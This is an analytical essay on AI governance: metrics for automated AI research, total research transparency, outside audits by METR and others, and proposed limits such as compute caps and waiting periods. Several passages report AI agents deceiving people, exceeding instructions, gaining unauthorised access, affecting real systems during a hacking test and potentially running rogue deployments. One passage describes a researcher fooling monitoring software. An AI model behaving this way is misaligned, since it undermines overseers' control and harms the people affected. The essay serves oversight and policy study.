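| AI involvement in major decisions, such as starting a training run | An AI system's mistakes could do more damage | Low to moderate | High |
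| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Research needs closer oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Defects in work that AI systems produce | Review is falling behind | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Actions AI systems may take without human approval | Staff have handed over more control | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Productivity gains that staff report | AI tools are more useful, or staff overrate them | High | Low |

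*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests others, such as the number and length of experiments that agents run.

No single figure is enough to show whether AI agents are taking over work from people. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so that computing makes up 60% of its research budget. If it spends $8 billion on computing the next year and its other spending stays the same, the share rises to 80%. Agents may have taken over work from people, or the company may have done one very large training run. A breakdown of computing by activity would show which of these happened.

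Chan and colleagues think governments should collect the first four quantities in the table confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Officials could use them to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement, or where to set the threshold for a limit. Confidentiality matters because even a coarse figure can reveal a lot. In September 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software developer, guessed that the jump began when staff got access to the unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

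These metrics could also be falsely reassuring. Suppose agents take over tasks that used to fill 90% of research time and finish them almost instantly, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. Research can then go at most ten times faster. If agents later learn to do the last 10%, the automation figure rises by only ten percentage points, but the tenfold limit no longer applies. Chan and colleagues warn of this kind of bottleneck, and add that most of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

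It would therefore make sense to report separately on the tasks that people still do. OpenAI has sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, and high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A rapid rise in agents' planning would be more worrying than another rise in the amount of code they write.

In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that metrics for recursive self-improvement did not yet exist. That objection is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures using methods from the research group Epoch AI. But Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports the number of agent-workdays per human workday, so the figures don't show which company is further along. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, neither company has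 proposed a level at which its metrics would trigger limits, and none of the metrics shows whether staff understand the work they approve.

People also disagree about whether this reporting should be compulsory. Fist and Khan want companies to publish most of these metrics voluntarily. They think the general technical knowledge is already common among frontier companies in the United States and China, so sharing it would reveal little. They would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants a federal framework to include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

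A bipartisan House bill would let federal evaluators request companies' own metrics, including estimates of how much work AI systems complete without human review. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, the bill ties this power to the testing agreements between companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models.

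The weakness of voluntary reporting is that companies choose what to report. Fortune reported that, just before OpenAI published its productivity figures, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Requiring companies to report a short list of items to officials in confidence seems better than relying on goodwill. The list could start with the breakdown of computing and the share of training changes that experts review, because officials would need both to enforce a limit on automated research.

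### Plan A's total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes much further. In its "Plan A", the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. Under "total research transparency", the public could see almost everything a company's own AI researchers can see, and anyone could pay to run experiments on the latest models.

The plan divides computing between two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. People can send in any request, but only verified model outputs may leave, which protects the weights from theft. Research data centres train new models and run experiments. AI systems that do AI research must also run there, under stricter controls.

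A research data centre would keep its information in three databases:

- The closed database holds model weights, some training data and some technical settings. No human can look inside it, including the company's own researchers.
- The internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Only people inside the centre's security boundary can read it directly.
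- The public database records everything that enters or leaves the centre. Anyone can request material from the internal database, and whatever they get becomes public.

Information could go out to the public database at only about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for that capacity. The cap is meant to stop anyone smuggling out model weights. Copying one terabyte of weights at that speed would take about 12 days, which would give monitors time to notice a theft, but the cap could not prevent one by itself. Finished weights would go to the inference data centres through a much faster channel.

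Most customers' conversations would stay private, but operators would have to log high-risk uses such as research relevant to engineered pandemics.

With this access, scientists could test a company's safety case themselves, and engineers at rival companies could point out a dangerous training method. But companies would lose most of their trade secrets. The AI Futures Project estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under this plan. The estimate is still 47% if researchers and auditors work inside a security boundary and release only approved reports, because researchers would go home knowing the ideas. It falls to about 14% only if staff must stay on site with their communications cut off. If these guesses are roughly right, moderate secrecy protects much less than companies might hope.

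### Would openness calm competition?

The AI Futures Project argues that sharing research would remove much of the incentive to race. A better algorithm is valuable to a company largely because its rivals don't have it. If they can all read about it immediately, the company gains much less by finding it first.

One of its examples is "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read instead of text. This might make models more capable, but monitors would lose the written reasoning they rely on. Today a company might develop neuralese because it fears a rival will do so first. Under Plan A, the company could see that no rival was trying, and it would have to share any advantage it gained.

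This argument is fairly convincing for algorithms, but companies would still compete for chips, data and customers. If they all used the same methods, the company with the most computing power would benefit most, so the race might move to buying chips. Openness would also help slower companies reach the frontier, but each company would have less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals would get for free. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger. Fist and Khan recall that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020, and Google detailed scaling laws in 2022. Competition intensified anyway, though neither company was sharing everything and no rule bound their rivals.

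Partial disclosure could make a race worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly shifts computing power towards internal use, its competitors may feel they have to speed up their own automated research. They would learn that they were falling behind, but not how to catch up. Sharing only a little may therefore not have the calming effect that the AI Futures Project expects from sharing everything, which is another reason to keep company-level figures confidential.

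The most serious objection to total transparency is that nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is public. In an example from *AI 2040*, a company sees a promising way to achieve continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from fairly little data, and companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. A model that learns this way could pick up new abilities after release, so testing it beforehand would no longer show that it was safe. The AI Futures Project admits that the discovery would also be "a huge gift" to any secret AI projects.

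Plan A would reduce the number of such discoveries by having regulators slow the search for new algorithms and steer companies towards progress that is harder to copy, such as larger training runs. Total transparency depends on these limits, because a government that made companies publish their methods without restricting their research would be giving every new technique to anyone with enough chips. Publishing safety tests or automation figures is much less risky, because they don't show how to build a better model.

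Openness might also discourage some safety research, since a company that looked for misbehaviour in its models would have to publish what it found. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback.

METR had more limited access when it assessed the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. The assessment, published in May 2026, used information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) explains that every question had to have an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether the companies' models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said no. It could not ask them to describe their training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering problems it hadn't already thought of. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a few people at METR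 could discuss all the evidence. Once they could talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up.

Cotra thinks total transparency would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Regulators would not have to anticipate every loophole, because researchers at competing companies could object when someone broke the spirit of a rule. A company would also find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into systems that governments and armies depend on.

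But she calls the plan "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. She thinks such a system could achieve a lot, but that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

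## How could outsiders check what developers report?

METR wants to build a system of outside auditors because developers supply nearly all the evidence about themselves. They choose what to measure, and a reader of a system card cannot see what they left out. The six main ways for outsiders to check this evidence require very different amounts of access.

| Method | Access needed | Who pays | What it can detect | How it fails |
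|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The company's risk report, ideally unredacted | Reviewer's donors | Weak arguments, errors, missing evidence | The company selects the evidence |
| Outside testing | The model, ideally before release and without safeguards | Tester's donors, or a government | Dangerous abilities and misbehaviour in tests | Too little time; tests that are too easy |
| Licensed private audit | Records, systems and staff | Usually the company | Breaches of a written standard | Companies pick lenient auditors |
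| Embedded evaluators | Continuing, employee-like access | Evaluator's donors, in METR's case | Gaps between policy and practice | The company ends access; evaluators get too close to staff |
| Government inspectors | Whatever the law lets them demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on companies | The same gaps, plus what a company would rather withhold | Too few experts; findings stay secret |
| Whistleblowers | What they see at work | Nobody, but they risk their jobs | Deliberate concealment | Retaliation; partial knowledge |

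### Reviewing the company's documents

In a document review, a developer argues in writing that its models are safe enough, and outside experts look for weaknesses in the argument. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports this way in 2026.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

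The October review dealt with misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm in July was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion is not very reassuring, because the models' capabilities are growing quickly.

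The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

The two versions also differed in the section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

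METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer could truthfully report 1.97 as "less than two", so a regulator enforcing a limit at two would want the exact figure.

### Testing the models

Testing lets outsiders produce their own evidence, but for most American models they need the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations since 2023. METR tested every OpenAI and Anthropic model on the list in partnership with the developer. The only models it tested without the developer's involvement were from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it access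 to their models and let it use them for free.

An outside evaluation can be brief, and closer to a document review than to an independent test. METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

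Some models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure fully. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic.

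Testers can also miss abilities that come from the software around a model. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, points out that a weaker model with better software could outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing a complete agent is expensive, and testers' methods vary so much that their results are hard to compare.

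Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI itself published the results in August. The test revealed serious misbehaviour but also caused some of it, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on. This was its standard practice for such tests, but it has since ended the practice.

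### Licensed private auditors

METR chooses its own methods, and nobody licenses it. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more formal system, in which a government commission would license private bodies that are technically skilled and independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, then regularly audit the developers that chose to join.

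In return, a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The commission would also check the private bodies and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored violations.

This would give companies a reason to accept audits without a law forcing them to. Private bodies could also pay more than a government agency, which matters because few people have the necessary skills. But victims of misuse would find it harder to get compensation from a certified developer, and developers would choose their own auditors.

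Auditors may be lenient if the companies they check choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds and could take their business to a rival. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Under Ball's plan, a lax auditor could lose its licence, but only if the commission had enough expertise to recognise a lax audit. It would probably be better for the commission to assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a levy on the industry, although companies might then be less willing to join.

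### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss a lot when a developer's models and how it uses them change every week. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who instead has continuing, employee-like access to the developer.

METR took a step towards outside checking in May 2026 with its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed four AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. It examined what the AI agents could do, whether they would attempt harm and whether safeguards would stop them. METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It studied their behaviour by collecting incidents from published documents, private company reports and its own tests.

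METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

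One part of the study was possible only from inside a company. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plan almost immediately with them. Current models have to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to get past the monitoring in the same way.

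In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

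Six METR employees have desks and laptops at Anthropic and use much the same internal tools as its risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic decides what belongs in these categories, according to EconoTimes. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

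METR's most detailed assessment of Anthropic began before that announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

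Both figures are very uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Its main evidence was Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers still drew large conclusions; Mowshowitz (2026), for example, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

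For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than the one it announced for embedded evaluators in October. The public may therefore learn more from future assessments.

Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

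That search covered too many transcripts for six people to check such a company by reading them. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had about a one in 12,000 chance of including any of the four. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged. An evaluator who has to rely on the company's own model for such a search should at least test the search first, by planting fake incidents and counting how many it finds.

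Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, and that its lack of independence is the most serious problem. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also argues that free tokens are worth a lot of money, and that a $10 million grant to METR came from a programme that had been funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, though Gyges considers this the least of the problems.

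METR's record in 2026 makes the charge that it lacks independence less convincing. It publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, corrected its survey and suggested that the company had crossed its own warning threshold. But in each review METR also agreed that the current risk was low, so Anthropic had little reason to end the relationship. METR's independence would face a harder test if it concluded that Anthropic should stop a valuable training run.

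### Bank examiners and government inspectors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the resident examiners at large American banks. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency monitor the largest banks all year, sometimes working on site. They can demand records, question managers and examine individual loans. They usually tell the bank privately what it must fix. If it refuses, the regulator can issue orders, impose fines or remove executives.

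Banks pay for much of this through fees to the regulators, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Senior examiners generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they have just supervised. METR's team has similar access to Anthropic but none of the examiners' powers, and its access depends on the company's consent. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners must keep most of theirs confidential.

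Legal powers do not guarantee that examiners will act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors recognised many of the problems but did not press the bank hard enough to fix them. AI inspectors could make the same mistake, especially if forcing a delay would cost a company billions of dollars and officials were unsure how serious the danger was.

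The EU's AI Office already has the power to demand information and test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains only a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for federal legislation to include auditing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators' funding, access and independence.

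A law could give evaluators a right of access that doesn't depend on companies' consent and that companies could not withdraw. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder, because most people who understand how frontier companies train models either work for those companies or could earn far more there. Governments could borrow experts from groups such as METR, but then the same few people might advise a company, evaluate it and help write the rules.

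### What whistleblowers can report

Employees may know about something their company has hidden from its evaluators. SB 53 protects such employees in California if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

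Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to learn about such a risk must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. This is a serious gap because much dangerous AI research is legal. SB 53 also doesn't specifically protect employees who go to a journalist.

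The EU protects whistleblowers more broadly in some ways. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has a confidential channel for such reports. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2025, would also cover contractors.

Even a well-protected employee often sees only one part of the company. This problem may grow as AI agents do more of the research, because few or no people might know about a violation. Inspectors could partly make up for this by privately interviewing randomly chosen staff, since someone who would never file a complaint might still answer a direct question honestly.

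### Is auditing premature?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that people are asking auditors to verify things that nobody yet knows how to measure. For example, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. The companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to verify or disprove. If an evaluator approved them, the public would learn mainly that the evaluator found them convincing.

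Cotra would have outsiders investigate first, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competing companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share in private for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who have much less to gain from faster AI development than company employees do, could help write the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly one.

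Anthropic replies that it cannot publish everything, because some of the evidence would help malicious people or has commercial value. In the November assessment, even a company that had invited METR in would not let it publish most of the best evidence. Confidential audits may be the only way for outsiders to examine such material, although Cotra is right that the public then has to trust the auditor's judgement.

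Another reply is that Congress created national bank examiners in the 1860s, long before anyone had modern methods of measuring financial risk, and the examiners learned on the job. However, they could learn from repeated bank failures, while people might not get a second chance after losing control of a very powerful AI system.

Cotra's objection also applies much less to some rules than to others. An auditor does not need a science of loss of control to find out how a company divides its computing power, when it started a training run or whether a person approved a change to the training code. Cotra considers checking compliance a valuable role. But if a limit depends on whether a model's risk is "low", auditors have no agreed way to measure that risk, and two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

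## What limits on development have been proposed, and how would each work?

Some of the proposed limits would require auditors only to count chips or operations, while others would require them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Most of the proposals are a few months old. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project sketched four options for the US government. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. In December, a Californian senator introduced a bill containing versions of two of the AI Futures Project's options.

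| Limit | What auditors would check | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Operations used to train each model | Better algorithms; a series of smaller runs |
| Minimum shares of computing power | How a company divides its chips | Research by "customers" or on hidden chips |
| Waiting period before a model may do AI research | Which model did which work | Research by outside firms; small exempt models |
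| Limit on the speed of progress | How fast capabilities improve | Deliberately poor test results |
| Maximum level of risk | The chance of a catastrophe | Pressure on the assessors |

### Ceilings on training compute

A ceiling on training compute forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. A regulator could add a lower threshold, above which inspectors would watch the run, test the model at intervals and stop the training if it looked dangerous. With thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, for example, a developer could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations under inspection but would need special permission to use 2 × 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues' draft international agreement includes a ceiling.

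Inspectors could check the total against data-centre records, but the rule would have to specify what counts. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more work than multiplying two 4-bit numbers, so the regulator would need an agreed conversion between them.

The total would also have to include the training of earlier models. Otherwise a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations, then train it further twice, using the same amount and a new name each time. The final model would have had 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations of training, although no single run exceeded the limit. But a small company that slightly adjusted a large published model would then have to count that model's operations too, and might need permission for a trivial change.

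Better algorithms are harder to deal with. If developers need only a third as many operations each year to get the same result, a regulator would have to cut a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ within three years to hold capability constant. The lower ceiling would probably cover many companies that nobody had meant to regulate.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, raises another objection to rules that only delay training runs. Companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not yet use, creating what Lifland calls a "software overhang". When the regulator allowed a larger run, capabilities might jump. In the meantime, China or someone else could steal the unused algorithms. The overhang grows with time, so a ceiling on its own seems better suited to a short emergency than to lasting regulation.

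### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's second option restricts how a company divides its computing power. At least 70% would have to serve outside customers, and at least 25% would have to go to safety research that the company publishes. The company could use up to 5% to develop more capable models.

Suppose, for example, that Larkspur, the invented company from earlier sections, has 100,000 identical chips and divides them as in an illustration from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Suppose also that the percentages apply only to chips in use, and that software that screens customers' requests for misuse counts as serving customers.

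| Use | Chips now | Chips under the 70% and 25% rules |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 25,000 | 65,100 |
| Safety and other research that does not improve capabilities | 4,000 | 23,250 |
| Developing more capable models | 64,000 | 4,650 |
| Idle (spares, repairs, new equipment) | 7,000 | 7,000 |

Larkspur would lose 93% of the chips it uses to develop better models. The treatment of idle chips matters because if the percentages applied to all 100,000 chips, only 5,000 would be left for everything else, fewer than the 7,000 Larkspur already has idle.

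Larkspur would also need its customers to send 2.6 times as much work. It could cut prices, or let its models spend longer on each request. If customers still wanted only 30,000 chips' worth of work, Larkspur could use at most 42,857 chips, of which 2,143 could go to capability research. More than half its chips would sit idle. The limit would therefore hurt a company with weak sales far more than a popular one, and might entrench today's leaders.

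A fixed share also allows more research as a company grows. If Larkspur doubled its chips every year, its 5% share would be 74,400 chips after four years, more than it uses for capability research now. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government regularly measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

Research done with the safety share has to be public because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. If Larkspur used these chips to improve its models, it would pay the full cost and its rivals would get the results for free. But Larkspur might also avoid testing its newest designs to keep them secret, which would make the safety research less useful.

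The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it all on capabilities. The share would rise to 25% only once the arrangement was producing safety research without too much capability research. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. They could withhold code that revealed a model's design, and auditors with access to the full records would rule on other redactions.

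Even so, the AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the safety share would help capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computing would. On that assumption, Larkspur's 4,650 chips would achieve roughly what 9,300 could.

The most obvious way to cheat is through a friendly customer. Larkspur could have another company use its model to produce training data, count the work as serving customers, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Larkspur could also rent chips that its auditors didn't know about. Lifland points out that auditors must check both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that the company has no others.

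Larsen and Dean, who also write for the AI Futures Project, revised the plan in November. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Larsen and Dean suggest replacing the two minimum shares with a cap on capability research, for example 15% of computing power. Under a 15% cap, Larkspur could use 15,000 chips to develop better models, about three times as many as under the August plan, and would have more freedom in how it used the rest.

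The cap is simpler for companies, but it requires somebody to decide which research improves capabilities, a problem that publication was meant to avoid. Larsen and Dean would count any work that does so, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that there are many edge cases. A strict reading would discourage some useful safety research, and a loose one would let companies relabel their ordinary work as safety research.

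The chips for safety research may also not need to come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking them from capability research with taking them from customers, using an economic model that limits how much service customers may lose. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed was 75%, moving chips from customers to safety research cut it to 51%. That was within one percentage point of the probability under the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. The result depends on how quickly extra safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Still, it suggests regulators should find out whether safety teams are short of chips before assuming that only a slowdown can help them.

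### Letting only older models do AI research

The AI Futures Project's third option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The project recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares, not both.

A nine-month rule would bar a company from using a new model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Larkspur finished training its model in June 2027, and its engineers used it to write code that summer. Under the rule, they could not have used it for AI research until March 2028, six months after its release to customers in September 2027. Companies now usually use their best models before the public does, so the rule would give outsiders a chance to find problems before a model helped build its successor. It would also delay a model with hidden goals from passing them on.

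The rule barely slows developers if AI turns out not to speed up research much, because an older model would then be nearly as useful as a new one. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much might therefore accept the rule more readily than a cut in computing power. If they are wrong, the nine-month wait slows developers a lot, at the point when a limit is most needed.

To enforce this limit, auditors would have to check what a model was doing and decide whether it was AI research. Writing a payroll program clearly isn't, and improving training code clearly is, but writing software to manage a data centre could be either. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. Another option is to let companies use new models for safety research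 only if they publish the work.

A company might also ask an outside firm to do research with the new model and then use the results. Or it might rent a rival's latest model, as any other customer could. The rule also doesn't limit human researchers or the number of chips. Once a nine-month-old model is good enough to do most of the research itself, a company could run many copies of it, and the wait would no longer keep people in charge.

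### Amodei's legislative principles

In his September essay, Amodei gave two main reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of agents had pursued a goal by means nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. He thought researchers could learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two would be useful.

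His plan had three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Häggström (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that figures for the slowdown came only in November.

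In the November essay, Amodei still rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes five principles for American legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes them at length:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
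- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models.
- All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would restrict the use of new models to improve future ones.
- The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let the government block training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, as well as commercial releases. This clears up whether "deployment" in his earlier plan included use inside the company. A defined administrative process would govern these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, given how little anyone knows about measuring the risk.

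The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei wants to distinguish routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from "full RSI", his name for recursive self-improvement without human involvement or understanding. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future models. A government agency could extend this period substantially.

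This is a shorter version of the nine-month rule. Larkspur's engineers could start using their new model for AI research in August or September 2027, around the time customers got it. A company might avoid even that delay by splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of which counts as "significantly more capable". A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

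A waiting period alone would not prevent full RSI, which Amodei says is the aim. Once the 90 days were over, the model could design its successor with no human involved. A 90-day wait for every generation would still allow about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, not counting training time. To prevent full RSI, the agency would have to be willing to lengthen the wait or block the next training run.

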